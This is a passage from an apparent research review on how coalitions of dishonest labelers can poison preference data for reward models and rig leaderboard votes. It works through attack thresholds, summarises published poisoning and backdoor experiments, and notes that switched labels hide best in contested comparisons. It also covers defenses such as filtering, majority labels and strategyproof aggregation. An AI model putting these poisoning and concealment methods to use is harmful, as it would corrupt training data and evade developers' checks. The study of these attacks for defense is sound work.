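A coalition's labels count most on contested comparisons when each comparison has many labels and the coalition wants to reverse the ranking of a particular pair, or when strong optimization will magnify any small remaining gap. Labels on consensus comparisons can count for more when the coalition wants to shrink a large gap or shift a general tendency that many comparisons reflect.

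Contested comparisons do help a coalition hide its dishonest labels. If half of honest labelers choose B, another vote for B attracts no attention. A vote for a plainly worse answer can stand out even when it is the only label, as GPT-5.1's verdicts on the two Chatbot Arena upsets suggest, and a developer who collects several labels may discard it as an outlier. The labels that would move a reward gap furthest are therefore often the easiest for a developer to catch.

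## Whether widely agreed data raises the number of labels a coalition needs

Training a reward model mostly on comparisons that people agree about helps protect the preferences they share, but it does much less to protect the ones they dispute. Nearly everyone prefers a correct answer to a wrong one, for example, so a coalition would have to outweigh a large majority to reverse that preference.

The argument that widely agreed data protects against coalitions relies on a linear threshold, meaning that the number of votes a coalition needs grows in proportion to the total. Xia proved that this holds for many voting rules when the leader's margin is a fixed share of the votes. Leaderboards fit this pattern too, since changing the leader took a far larger share of the votes on MT-bench than on Chatbot Arena.

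Large leads also keep honest disagreement from changing a ranking. Jha found that experts and crowdworkers ranked MultiPref's six models identically, even though they often disagreed about individual comparisons. On a leaderboard of ten models, the same amount of disagreement would have a 0.86 probability of changing the ranking.

In each case, though, the lead protects only the outcome that has it. A reward model also has to rank responses on which people have no shared preference.

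### Quality and a disputed value

Suppose a linear reward model has two features. One is quality, which everyone wants, and the other is a disputed value, such as how much a response draws on religious faith. The reward is

r = q × quality + v × value

and fitting sets the weights q and v. In some comparisons, the responses differ by one unit of quality and have the same amount of the value. About 88 percent of labelers choose the better response, so q is 2. In the other comparisons, the responses are equally good but differ by one unit of the value. Honest labelers split evenly on these, so v is zero on average.

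The loss on the quality comparisons depends only on the weight q, and the loss on the value comparisons depends only on the weight v, so adding quality comparisons does not change the fitted value of v.

With 10,000 value labels, v has a standard deviation of 0.02, and each switched label moves it by 0.0004, so a coalition must switch 50 labels to move v by one standard deviation. If two responses to a new prompt are equally good, the chance that the one with more of the value ranks higher then rises from 50 to 84 percent. Those 50 labels are one in 400 of the dataset if it also has 10,000 quality labels, and one in 20,000 if it has 990,000.

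Agreed data helps more when the new responses differ in quality. Suppose A is better by 0.2 units, which is worth 0.4 in log-odds, while B has one more unit of the value. A's lead is 0.2q − v, which starts at 0.4, so the coalition has to raise v to 0.4. This requires switching roughly 990 labels, to cut the share of value labels that go against the value from 50 percent to about 40 percent. The threshold grows linearly with the number of value labels, not with the size of the dataset.

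The coalition could also lower q by switching quality labels, and the number of switches this takes does depend on how many quality labels there are. With 1,000, about 380 switches bring q down to zero and erase A's lead, and with 2,000 it takes about 760. Once there are about 5,000, targeting value labels always takes fewer switches, so the threshold stays at 990 however many quality labels the developer adds. Adding more then only makes the coalition's labels a smaller share of the total.

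### When agreed comparisons bear on the dispute

The two weights can be fitted separately because each pair of responses differs in only one feature. Suppose instead that the better response has one more unit of the value in half of the 100,000 quality comparisons and one less in the other half, and that labelers still choose it 88 percent of the time in both halves. These labels keep v near zero, because a nonzero v would predict different rates in the two halves. Moving v by one standard deviation then takes about 114 switches instead of 50, and erasing A's lead takes roughly 5,000 instead of 990.

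Agreed data can also make the coalition's task easier. If the better response always has one more unit of the value, the quality labels fix only the sum q + v, at 2. Raising v then lowers q by the same amount, and A's lead becomes 0.2 × (2 − v) − v = 0.4 − 1.2v. The coalition only needs to raise v to 1/3, which takes about 830 switches. This could happen with length if the better answers in a dataset are usually longer.

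Developers who test a reward model on comparisons that reviewers agree on may not notice such a change. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on training chatbots with user traffic, compared trained reward models with untrained ones. Training hardly improved accuracy on randomly chosen pairs judged by a single reviewer, but it raised one model's accuracy by 4.02 points on pairs where three reviewers agreed. Unanimous pairs are therefore useful for measuring progress, but in the two-feature model, a test on pairs that differ only in quality would give the same accuracy whatever the coalition did to v.

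A coalition also needs comparisons between responses that differ on the disputed value. Zhang and colleagues, who built Community Alignment, relabeled responses to PRISM's prompts with a language model that always chose the response closer to a given value, such as traditional or secular values. This amounts to a coalition that controls every label. Models fine-tuned on ordinary responses still expressed the value about as often as before, with win rates against the original model close to chance. When the researchers generated responses that deliberately differed in values, the win rates rose to around 70 to 90 percent. This evidence is indirect because none of their methods fitted a separate reward model. It suggests that uniform responses can protect against a coalition, though they also prevent honest labelers from teaching the model anything about the value.

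### How much disagreement preference data contains

Few datasets allow a direct answer, because developers rarely publish each labeler's choices. Jha notes, for example, that HelpSteer2's main release contains only combined scores. The available measures differ greatly. The table compares MultiPref and HelpSteer3-Preference with the benchmark from *Omni-Reward* (2025), which covers several media and gives labelers written criteria. It also includes SynPref-40M, which Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assembled from 40 million public preference pairs in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. Kappa and alpha measure agreement beyond chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

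| Dataset | Measure | Result | Treatment of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | All four labelers chose the same response | At most 25 percent of comparisons | Keeps every label |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Weighted kappa after filtering | 0.89 | Drops outlying labels and widely split comparisons |
| Omni-Reward | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.70 | Removed 15 percent of samples for lack of consensus |
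| SynPref-40M | Controversy as rated by language models | 73.8 percent low, 20.0 medium, 6.2 high | Labels low-controversy pairs first and discards undecidable ones |

The MultiPref figure follows from Jha's counts. Four coin tosses would all match 12.5 percent of the time, so these labelers agreed more often than by chance but were far from consensus.

SynPref-40M appears much less contested, partly because information seeking and coding make up over 70 percent of it. Its ratings are also predictions about each pair rather than counts of how people chose. When people relabeled some of its human-verified pairs without help from language models, they matched the original labels on 81 percent of the objective pairs and 76 percent of the subjective ones. The 6.2 percent of pairs rated highly controversial still amount to about 2.5 million of the 40 million. A coalition interested in one disputed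 value would care how many of those pairs involve that value, which the overall percentage doesn't show.

HelpSteer3-Preference's high kappa is hard to interpret because of how Wang and colleagues filtered the labels. Labelers scored each comparison from −3 to 3, with no zero. Wang and colleagues kept three scores per comparison, which could differ by at most two points. They then rounded the average and excluded comparisons that rounded to zero from reward model training. If the three scores fell on both sides of zero, the two-point limit meant that each was −1 or 1, so their average rounded to zero. The reward model was therefore trained only on comparisons where the three remaining labelers chose the same response.

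Such agreement can arise by chance. Suppose every labeler tosses a coin to choose and reports the same strength of preference. Three labelers would all agree 25 percent of the time. With four, at least three would agree 62.5 percent of the time, and with five, at least three always would. Some comparisons that look unanimous after filtering may therefore have divided the original labelers almost evenly. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labeling, makes the broader criticism that developers can reach high agreement scores by removing the people or labels that diverge.

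### What filtering by agreement does to the threshold

Developers have good reasons to filter. Liu and colleagues found that adding 12 million uncurated pairs barely improved their reward model, while curated data improved it steadily. In early experiments, which they describe as under-studied, mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to rely on irrelevant features such as text format. But *CharacterFlywheel* found that lower-agreement data could still train a reward model effectively, though it cautions that factual tasks may need stricter standards.

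Filtering out every comparison that involves a disputed value removes the coalition's most direct target. The value's weight then depends on the starting model, any penalty the developer applies, and other features that tend to accompany the value.

Filtering by unanimity usually leaves some of these comparisons in. If the 10,000 value labels in the two-feature model come in groups of three and the developer keeps only unanimous groups, about a quarter of the groups survive by chance. When a share p of labelers favors the value, all three labels favor it with probability p³ and all three oppose it with probability (1 − p)³. The filter therefore cubes the odds and triples v. It also triples q if the quality comparisons have three labels each, so the ratio of the two weights stays the same. A coalition whose members can't see other people's labels still needs about 990 switches to erase A's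 lead.

If coalition members can see the other labels, about 290 labels are enough. One dissenting label removes a comparison from the data, so members can remove comparisons where the group would otherwise have unanimously rejected the value. Under HelpSteer3-Preference's rules, a dissenter has similar power when a comparison has only three labelers, but when it has five, the other four can outvote the dissenter.

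A stricter filter might leave only 100 of the 10,000 value labels. Switching five labels then moves v by one standard deviation, and switching about ten erases A's lead if q is unchanged. In this case, filtering reduces the number of labels a coalition must switch to change the value, provided it holds some of those that remain. With a strong penalty on large weights, though, so few labels could barely move v.

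The labels that train the filter can matter more than the labels it screens. Liu and colleagues trained a "gold" reward model on pairs verified by fewer than 20 human annotators. In the automatic stage, they kept a pair only if its label agreed with the gold model and with either another reward model or language model judges. This should catch many switched labels on questions of quality. But when two responses differ only in a disputed value, even a slight bias in the gold model could decide which labels survive. If the second check had the same bias, the filter would keep only the labels on that side, and evenly split labels would look unanimous.

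For example, if the gold model learns about the value from 100 evenly split labels, it has a 50 percent chance of favoring the value, and switching five of those labels raises that chance to 84 percent. The filter could then discard thousands of honest labels on the other side. Liu and colleagues didn't test for this, but they acknowledge that their labeling rules may miss minority preferences.

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) filters in the opposite direction. To train a reward model for a minority group, it keeps only the pairs on which the group's labels differ from a general reward model's. This leaves a third to a half of the data and makes training more efficient. But if a coalition within the group switched labels on comparisons that are widely agreed on, the filter would tend to keep the false labels and discard the honest ones.

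Whether a developer should filter out divided comparisons depends on what the labels are for. Coyne argues that checking agreement makes sense if labelers are applying the developer's standards or judging facts, but not if they represent a population, because a representative group may well disagree. Filtering would then also remove some of what the developer set out to measure.

### Firm disagreement and indifference

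An even split can mean that half of labelers firmly prefer each response, or that nobody cares and everyone chooses at random. The two cases produce the same data if each person gives one label, but different data once people label more than one comparison.

Suppose 100 people each give 100 of the 10,000 value labels. If they are indifferent, the standard deviation of v stays at 0.02. If they hold firm views, each person's labels all go the same way, as in the earlier example of short and long answers, and the standard deviation rises to 0.2. A's lead of 0.4 is then only two standard deviations instead of twenty, so the choice of labelers alone would put B ahead about 2 percent of the time.

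Developers can look for signs of which case they face. MultiPref lets labelers report ties and slight preferences, and *ResponseRank* notes that it also records how long they took. *PLC-DPO* (2026), which proposes a training method for noisy and ambiguous labels, divides MultiPref into unanimous comparisons, those with a dissenting minority, and those where a tie was the most common answer. But reported strength isn't always reliable. Most of HelpSteer3-Preference's scores cluster near "better" for one response or the other, but its multilingual scores cluster near zero. Wang and colleagues suggest this may be because the two labeling companies trained their workers differently.

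Forcing people to choose one response can hide that they find several acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), people could select more than one response, and usually did. On 79 percent of prompts, at least two responses met the majority threshold. If each person had been allowed only one choice, the votes might have looked like a dispute between responses that most of them accepted.

Asking the same person again is a more direct test. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found 44 cases in PRISM where someone rated the same response to the same prompt twice and gave scores 15 to 90 points apart. The search looked only for differences of at least 15 points, so it shows that unstable ratings exist but not how common they are.

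Many methods don't try to separate the two cases. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) treats disagreement as label noise and gives less weight to labelers who seem unreliable. It cites an estimate that 20 to 40 percent of preference pairs may be corrupted or inconsistent, though these could include some honest disagreement. Halpern and colleagues instead train on the share of labelers who chose each response. Fang and colleagues do the same but discard exact ties, which occur 37.5 percent of the time when four labelers choose at random. Discarding a tie loses little if the labelers were indifferent, but if they held firm and opposite views, it removes some of the clearest evidence of a dispute.

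## How many labels or votes experiments have needed

Researchers have changed the results of reward models and leaderboards with anywhere from about a dozen labels to tens of thousands. This was often a small share of the data, so developers can't dismiss small coalitions. But nearly every experiment uses a single dataset size, so its results can't show whether the threshold is square-root or linear. Most experiments also let an attacker choose which labels to change after seeing all the data, whereas a coalition controls only the comparisons the developer assigns to its members.

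### New votes on a leaderboard

A coalition can add its own votes to Chatbot Arena, but it can't drop other people's, as Huang and colleagues did. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, simulated adding votes, using about 1.7 million past votes on 129 language models. They set aside a tenth of the votes to represent other users, so the attacker faced about 1.53 million. The attacker tried to raise one model's rank by voting strategically in every comparison, including those between two other models.

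In tests on six models with an average starting rank of 92nd, 5,000 new votes gained 5 places, 20,000 gained 10 and 50,000 gained 22. When the attacker voted only in comparisons that involved the target model, 20,000 votes gained 5 places. Min and colleagues say that hundreds of votes can improve a model's rank, but the smallest number in their detailed results is 5,000. A few hundred could be enough when the next model up is only slightly ahead.

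That lead probably matters a lot. For 22 other models, many of them near the top, 20,000 votes gained only about 2 places on average, and several didn't move at all.

Votes can also affect a model that is not in the comparison, as the Bradley-Terry fit implies. In one test, 20,000 votes raised the target model by 5 or 6 places even though it never appeared in the comparisons. These figures assume that the attacker always knows which models wrote the responses. When the attacker knew this for only half of the comparisons, 20,000 votes raised the target model by 4 to 6 places instead of about 10.

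### Switched labels in reward models

In an early experiment on switched labels, Wang, Wu and colleagues (*RLHFPoison*, 2023) tried to make a chatbot's answers longer, which costs users more if a company charges by length. They switched 5 percent of about 330,000 labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of judgments about which of two responses is less harmful. They trained a reward model on the altered dataset and a language model on its rewards. On 73 percent of test prompts, this language model gave a longer answer than one trained with the original labels. The average length rose from 63 to 86 tokens (words or parts of words).

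The reward model changed less. It gave the longer of two responses the higher reward 42 percent of the time with the original labels and 50 percent with the altered ones. The attack had removed the model's tendency to favor short answers without making it favor long ones, and this was enough to lengthen most answers. Switching another 5 percent of labels, this time to favor exclamation marks, raised their frequency in responses from 1.7 to 76 percent.

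Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, used far fewer labels for a narrower aim, which was to move a single target up or down the reward model's ranking. They deliberately chose difficult targets, trying to promote the response with the lowest reward or demote the one with the highest.

The most extreme result came from a version of PKU-SafeRLHF with about 30,000 comparisons. Switching about 90 labels, or 0.3 percent, gave a 100 percent success rate for both aims. The researchers ran this test only once because of its cost.

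Wu and colleagues attribute the small number to the dataset's limited range of prompts and responses, many of which are identical. The target's reward then depends heavily on the labels for similar responses, and 90 may be a large fraction of those labels. Even a lopsided ranking gives little protection if few labels support it.

The effect carried over to the trained language model. Without switched labels, the model gave a randomly chosen target response less than 1 percent of the time. Switching 300 labels raised the rate to 93 percent, and switching 1,500 raised it to 99 percent.

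Results outside language models varied more. With 4,500 comparisons of Amazon product reviews, switching 45 labels gave a success rate of 60 to 70 percent, and switching 225 gave 100 percent. A linear reward model needed 450 switches to reach 100 percent. In tests on simulated robots, each with 1,250 comparisons, about 125 switches promoted a one-legged robot's worst movement with a success rate of 90 percent, while only 12 or 13 demoted its best movement with a success rate of nearly 100 percent. For two other robots, 125 switches promoted the worst movement with a success rate of just over 50 percent. The number of switches needed can thus differ tenfold or more between aims with the same amount of data.

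### Why one switched label has a fixed effect

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, studied a simplified version of direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains without a separate reward model. In their version, the log-odds of each label depend linearly on fixed features of the responses. They proved that switching a label changes the gradient of the loss by an amount that does not depend on the current weights. The gradient measures how strongly the labels together pull the weights in each direction.

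To see why, let p be the fitted chance that the first response wins, and let x be the difference between the two responses' features, multiplied by a constant that the developer sets. A label for the first response pulls the weights in the direction of x with strength 1 − p, so an expected label has little pull. A label for the second response pulls in the opposite direction with strength p. Switching from the first to the second therefore changes the total pull by

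(1 − p)x + px = x

and p cancels out. The same identity holds for linear reward models.

Training can settle on particular target weights only if the attacker's label switches cancel the gradient that the original labels produce at those weights. Let G be the length of that gradient and B the length of the largest change a single switch can make to it. The attacker needs at least G/B switches, even if every switch changes the gradient in the ideal direction.

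This bound is consistent with both linear and square-root thresholds. G grows in proportion to the number of labels, N, if the target weights stay a fixed distance from the honest fit, but only in proportion to √N if they stay within chance variation of that fit.

Yang and colleagues also give conditions under which no set of K switches can reach the target, which they call impossibility certificates. One of them uses μ, the largest overlap between the directions of any two shifts, where 0 means that all the shifts are perpendicular and 1 means that at least two lie along the same line. K shifts can add up to a squared length of at most

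B² × (K + μK(K − 1))

If G² is larger than this, K switches are too few. For example, with B = 1, μ = 0.2 and G = 10, 20 switches give at most 96, which is less than G² = 100, so the attacker needs at least 21. The simpler bound gives only 10. The other certificate limits the total shift to √K times the spectral norm of the matrix of shifts, which measures how far the shifts can add up in one direction.

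A certificate holds against every choice of K labels, including choices that no known algorithm would find. An attack may still be impossible when the condition fails. Each certificate also covers only one set of target weights. A coalition that wants B to rank above A would accept any weights that put B ahead, so the developer would have to rule out all of them. If two comparisons have nearly the same feature difference, μ is close to 1 and this certificate is hardly better than the simple bound.

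The researchers chose some labels from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, calculated the target that switching them would produce, and tested whether algorithms could recover those labels. In one test, they chose 7 labels among 50 comparisons, and two algorithms both found all 7. Other tests used 10 chosen labels among 401 comparisons. The researchers set the numbers 7 and 10 in advance, so neither measures how many labels an attacker needs.

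In October 2026, the same researchers used the fixed shift to design a defense, described in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026). The defense removes the K comparisons whose labels could shift the gradient most, where K is the developer's upper estimate of how many labels an attacker switched. Switching a label reverses the direction of its shift but not its size, so the developer can rank the comparisons without knowing which labels were switched.

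They prove that any K switches can then move the average gradient from its honest value by at most an amount roughly proportional to K/N. With K = √N, this bound shrinks like 1/√N, the same rate as chance variation, so the guarantee doesn't rule out a square-root coalition reversing a close outcome. In tests on three preference datasets, removing comparisons helped most when the attacker had concentrated on the labels with the largest possible effect.

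### The budgets side by side

The table gives the number of labels or votes in each experiment as a count, as a share of the data and as a multiple of √N. Min and colleagues added votes, while the others switched labels. One switch has the same effect as two added votes, so the numbers in the first two rows would be about half as large if counted in switches.

| Experiment | Aim and result | N | Labels or votes | Share of N | Multiple of √N |
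|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | Model gains 5 places | 1,530,000 | 5,000 | 0.33% | 4.0 |
| Min and colleagues | Model gains 22 places | 1,530,000 | 50,000 | 3.3% | 40 |
| Wang and colleagues | Longer answers on 73% of prompts | 330,000 | 16,500 | 5% | 29 |
| Wu and colleagues, chatbot responses | Lowest-ranked response promoted, 100% success | 30,000 | 90 | 0.3% | 0.5 |
| Wu and colleagues, chatbot after training | Target response given 93% of the time | 30,000 | 300 | 1% | 1.7 |
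| Wu and colleagues, product reviews | Lowest-ranked review promoted, 100% success | 4,500 | 225 | 5% | 3.4 |
| Wu and colleagues, one-legged robot | Worst movement promoted, 90% success | 1,250 | 125 | 10% | 3.5 |
| Yang and colleagues | Recover chosen switches | 50 | 7 | 14% | 1.0 |
| Yang and colleagues | Recover chosen switches | 401 | 10 | 2.5% | 0.5 |

Several multiples are close to 1, but this isn't evidence for a square-root law, because the researchers usually tried a few round percentages and a smaller budget might also have worked. The experiments also had different aims. Making a chatbot's answers longer in general is a much broader change than promoting one response.

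A result from one dataset size can't show how the required number of labels grows with the total, N. If the threshold is 90 switched labels out of 30,000, it could be a constant 90, 0.52√N or 0.3 percent of N. With 3 million labels, those thresholds would be 90, 900 and 9,000.

Fixed percentages are especially uninformative in large datasets. *TPO* (2026), a paper on making DPO more robust, tests the effect of switching 10 to 40 percent of the labels. In any dataset with more than 100 labels, 10 percent is more than √N. *SAFER* (2025) cites a study in which poisoning 0.5 percent of preference data was enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior triggered by a particular phrase. Half a percent is more than √N only if the dataset has more than 40,000 labels.

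### Changing the amount of data

No published experiment seems to vary the number of preference labels while holding a coalition's aim fixed. The nearest equivalent, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), concerns the documents on which language models first train. The attacker aimed to make a model produce degraded text whenever a trigger phrase appeared. 250 documents were enough for models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A threshold proportional to the square root of the amount of clean text would have risen about 4.5-fold, and a linear one 20-fold.

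The threshold probably stayed nearly constant because ordinary text rarely contains the trigger, so adding more did little to counteract the poisoned documents. A coalition of labelers might also face a nearly constant threshold if it targeted a rare phrase or an obscure subject. This is less likely if the coalition wants to change how a system handles a common dispute, because more data would usually include more honest labels on that dispute.

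Theory suggests that the threshold is much higher when an attacker wants to control a language model's whole policy, meaning its probabilities for every response. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many new comparisons the attacker must add to make the model follow a chosen policy. Yang, Xu and Lai describe this number as growing linearly with the amount of existing data, as one would expect when the target policy is fixed.

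Min and colleagues added as many as 100,000 honest votes alongside the attacker's 20,000, and the target model lost at most about one place. But these extra votes raise √N by only 3 percent and N by less than 7 percent, so neither a square-root nor a linear threshold predicts a noticeable change.

### Attackers who choose their labels

The attacker in *RLHFPoison* searches the whole dataset for the most useful labels to switch, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Kusaka and colleagues reduced the number of switches further, but they also assumed the attacker could search the whole dataset. A real labeler sees only some of the comparisons and must usually label each one without knowing what will come later.

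*RLHFPoison* also reports a version of the attack that switched the same number of labels, but drew them at random from the comparisons in which the shorter response had won. Careful selection more than doubled the effect, lengthening the average answer by 23 tokens instead of 10.

The random version resembles a coalition whose members always choose the longer response. If the shorter response would otherwise win about half the time, the members switch half of their labels, so they must provide a tenth of the dataset's labels to switch 5 percent of them. Wu and colleagues note that only 70 people labeled the dataset's 330,000 items, so as few as seven people could have provided a tenth of the labels.

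The narrower attack on a single response would be harder for so few labelers to copy. If a developer divided the 30,000 comparisons at random among 70 people, each would provide only one or two of the 90 labels the attacker selected. Other labels on similar responses might work almost as well, but the experiment doesn't show how many there were.

Wu and colleagues tested attackers who could see and switch labels in only part of the data. The attackers' success rate fell fairly slowly as that part shrank. Their position is closer to a coalition's, but they could still choose the best labels to switch within their part, and the tests used simulated robots and Atari games instead of language models.

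The leaderboard simulation comes closest to a real coalition in this respect, because the attacker could choose only how to vote, not which models to compare. With 50,000 votes, the attacker gained 21 places using only the public scores, compared with 22 using the full voting record.

Few of these experiments separate contested comparisons from consensus ones. *RLHFPoison* comes closest, because its main attack was restricted to the quarter of comparisons with the smallest reward gaps under the original reward model. Without that restriction, answers averaged 116 tokens instead of 86, and 17 percent were harmful instead of 10. Switching labels on near ties therefore lengthened answers less but was harder to notice, which fits the idea that contested comparisons are a good place to hide dishonest labels. However, the test doesn't isolate the effect of closeness, because removing the restriction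 also let the attacker choose pairs with larger differences in length. A small reward gap also doesn't necessarily mean that people are evenly divided.

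## Whether other ways of collecting and fitting labels change the threshold

Instead of pooling every label into one Bradley-Terry fit, developers can reduce each comparison to its majority label, fit each labeler separately, or give less weight to labelers who seem unreliable. Some of these methods stop one person from gaining by exaggerating, but under most of them a coalition of about the square root of the number of voters can still tip a close result. Who labels which comparison can matter as much as how the developer combines the labels.

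### Taking the majority label first

Many prominent developers replace the labels on each comparison with the majority's choice before fitting, according to the survey by Halpern and colleagues. If rewards can be set freely, the reward model then follows the Copeland rule instead of the Borda count. The Copeland rule ranks responses by how many others they beat in majority votes, regardless of the size of each majority.

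In the five-person color example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, red wins the most labels overall. But blue beats both red and green by three votes to two, so blue comes first under the Copeland rule.

The Copeland winner depends only on the sign of each pair's margin, so the Copeland rule is another generalized scoring rule and the square-root law still applies. However, the rule changes which outcomes count as close. In the earlier worked example, with 10,000 labels per pair, A beat B by 55% to 45% but had a weaker record than B against C, and pooled fitting left A and B tied. Under the Copeland rule, A ranks first because it beats both B and C. A coalition would have to switch about 500 labels to overturn A's 1,000-label lead over B, and the number of switches needed grows in proportion to the data.

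Changing the fitting method can also make it easier for a small coalition to affect the ranking. Suppose people split evenly between A and B, 80 percent prefer A to C, and 60 percent prefer B to C. Pooled fitting gives A a lead of 2,000 wins over B. Under the Copeland rule, A and B both beat C, so the comparison between them decides which ranks higher, and 50 switches from A to B raise B's chances of ranking above A from 50 to 84 percent.

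With majority labels, a coalition also either flips a comparison's training label or has no effect on it. If 950 of 1,000 labels favor A, switching 20 of them to B shrinks the reward gap under pooled fitting but leaves the majority label unchanged. If only 510 favor A, the same 20 switches change the majority label to B.

Shared parameters complicate this, as they do for the Borda count. Ge and colleagues proved that when the reward is a linear function of shared features, any method that uses only majority preferences must sometimes reverse a unanimous preference. They designed a variant of the Copeland rule that avoids such reversals, but they did not prove that it resists coalitions.

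### Majorities of three

A majority of three people is much easier to capture than a majority of 10,000. Any two coordinated labels decide the comparison. If a coalition holds a share s of all the labels, and the developer assigns them at random, the chance that it holds at least two of the three on a given comparison is

3s²(1 − s) + s³ = 3s² − 2s³

A coalition that supplies a tenth of the labels controls 2.8 percent of comparisons outright. It can also win a comparison with a single label if one of the two honest labelers agrees with it. The table shows how often the coalition's side wins the training label if its members always vote the same way.

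| Coalition's share of labels | Holds at least two of three | Even split, one label | Even split, majority of three | 95-5 against, one label | 95-5 against, majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 5% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 0.7% | 52.5% | 53.7% | 9.8% | 2.7% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 55% | 57.5% | 14.5% | 5.7% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 60% | 64.8% | 24% | 14.5% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 65% | 71.8% | 33.5% | 26.1% |

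Taking the majority vote removes much of the coalition's influence on consensus comparisons but increases it by about half on contested ones, where a slight advantage in each vote becomes a larger advantage in the majority.

Deciding each comparison by majority vote hardly changes the threshold. Suppose 10,000 evenly split comparisons all bear equally on one question, such as whether shorter answers are better, and the majority of three labels decides each one. A coalition needs about 200 randomly assigned labels to move the result by one standard deviation. If the developer pooled all 30,000 labels instead, the coalition would need about 173. Majority voting helps coalition members more if they can see the other labels. They then need to switch only about 50 labels, compared with 87 under pooling, because three honest labelers split two to one three quarters of the time, and one switch then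 reverses the result.

When each comparison has only one label, that label is the majority, so the two methods are the same. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that RLHF respects pairwise majorities in this case. But each majority is then a single person, who may belong to the coalition.

### Fitting each labeler separately

A developer who knows who gave each label can fit a separate reward for each labeler and then combine the results. Averaging these rewards gives labelers a reason to exaggerate. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two features and two labelers, each of whom values only one feature. Response A has half a unit of each feature, and response B has three quarters of a unit of the first and none of the second. A wins if both labelers report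 honestly, but if the one who values the first feature pretends to dislike the second, B wins and that labeler gets three quarters of a unit instead of half.

Their alternative, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, works as follows. (An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a labeler's choices most probable.)

1. Fit a linear reward to each labeler's choices.
2. Surround each labeler's fitted weights with a confidence set, which contains the weights that are plausible given the data.
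3. Choose one plausible set of weights for each labeler and take the median for each feature separately. Repeat this for every possible choice to get a set of plausible medians.
4. Choose the policy that does best under the least favorable of those medians.

The main theorem concerns one labeler's incentive to lie. Let k be the number of labelers, n the number of comparisons each one labels, and d the number of features. Whatever the other labelers report, one labeler's gain from misreporting is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a constant times

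κ × √((d + ln(k/δ)) / n)

where κ is smaller when the labeler's comparisons cover the range of possible behavior better. Quadrupling n roughly halves the bound. With unlimited data the method is exactly strategyproof, meaning that no labeler can gain by misreporting.

The theorem assumes that everyone's reward is linear in known features, and that a policy can raise or lower each feature without affecting the others. The second assumption is hard to satisfy for language models, because more detailed answers are usually longer. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that without this assumption, an exactly strategyproof method can't guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable average satisfaction. Their proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that a strategyproof voting rule with at least three possible winners always follows one fixed voter's preferences.

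Even when the assumptions hold, the method may choose a policy that leaves people less satisfied on average than the best one would. One of the two terms in the bound on this loss is proportional to k/√n, where k is the number of labelers and n is the number of comparisons each one labels. To keep this term small, n must be far larger than k². In HH, with 115 labelers and about 1,470 comparisons each, k/√n is about 3. Ignoring constants, reducing it to 0.1 would take more than a million comparisons per labeler.

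The other part reflects the difference between the median and the average, and in the published bound it shrinks as labelers are added. The shrinkage is correct if opinions are spread symmetrically, but not in general. If 60 percent of labelers want a weight of 1 and 40 percent want −3, the median stays at 1 and the average at −0.6 however many labelers there are.

### What a median can and can't resist

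Suppose 600 labelers want a weight of −1 on some feature and 401 want +1. The average is about −0.2. If three of the 401 always choose the response with more of the feature, their fitted weights could reach, say, +100, which would raise the average to +0.1. The median would stay at −1 unless the coalition won over 100 of the 600, a tenth of all labelers.

Suppose 501 labelers want −1 and 500 want +1. If one person changes sides, the median jumps from −1 to +1, while the average moves by only 0.002. A median protects well against a few extreme reports, but it is very sensitive to small changes when people fall into two camps of nearly equal size.

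In the proof of the strategyproofness theorem, the best policy with unlimited data sets each feature to its maximum if the median weight is positive and to its minimum if it is negative. Only the sign of the median matters, so a majority vote in effect decides each feature, with a square-root threshold when the two sides are expected to tie.

Each person counts as one voter, so nobody gains influence by labeling more comparisons. People who already favor a feature can't add to its support by overstating their view, so the coalition has to recruit people who would otherwise have reported the opposite.

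### Voting on each question, or picking a person at random

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, ask how to combine people's preferences once they are known, leaving aside how developers estimate them. They also assume linear rewards. One approach they study is voting by issues, in which people vote separately on each question that the system will face. Only the direction of a person's preference counts, and extra support for an answer can never hurt it. They prove that every method of this kind is strategyproof and gives people what they want when everyone has the same preferences.

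Their definition of strategyproofness covers one person's misreport, with everyone else's report held fixed. A group can still gain by trading votes. Suppose 1,000 people vote on two proposals by simple majority, so that nobody can gain by misreporting alone. Twenty of them strongly support the first proposal and slightly oppose the second, another twenty have the reverse preferences, and the other 960 toss coins. If everyone votes honestly, each proposal has about a 50 percent chance of passing. If the 40 people with preferences agree to vote for both proposals, each has about a 90 percent chance.

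A random dictatorship avoids this sensitivity to near ties. For each question, the system picks a person at random and gives the answer that person prefers. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this is a form of voting by issues, and that a single model can reproduce its average effects, exactly or as closely as desired. A coalition with 2 percent of the people decides 2 percent of the answers, whether everyone else is evenly split or nearly unanimous. Vote trading still works, but each extra vote changes the probabilities only slightly, so there is no threshold for the coalition to cross.

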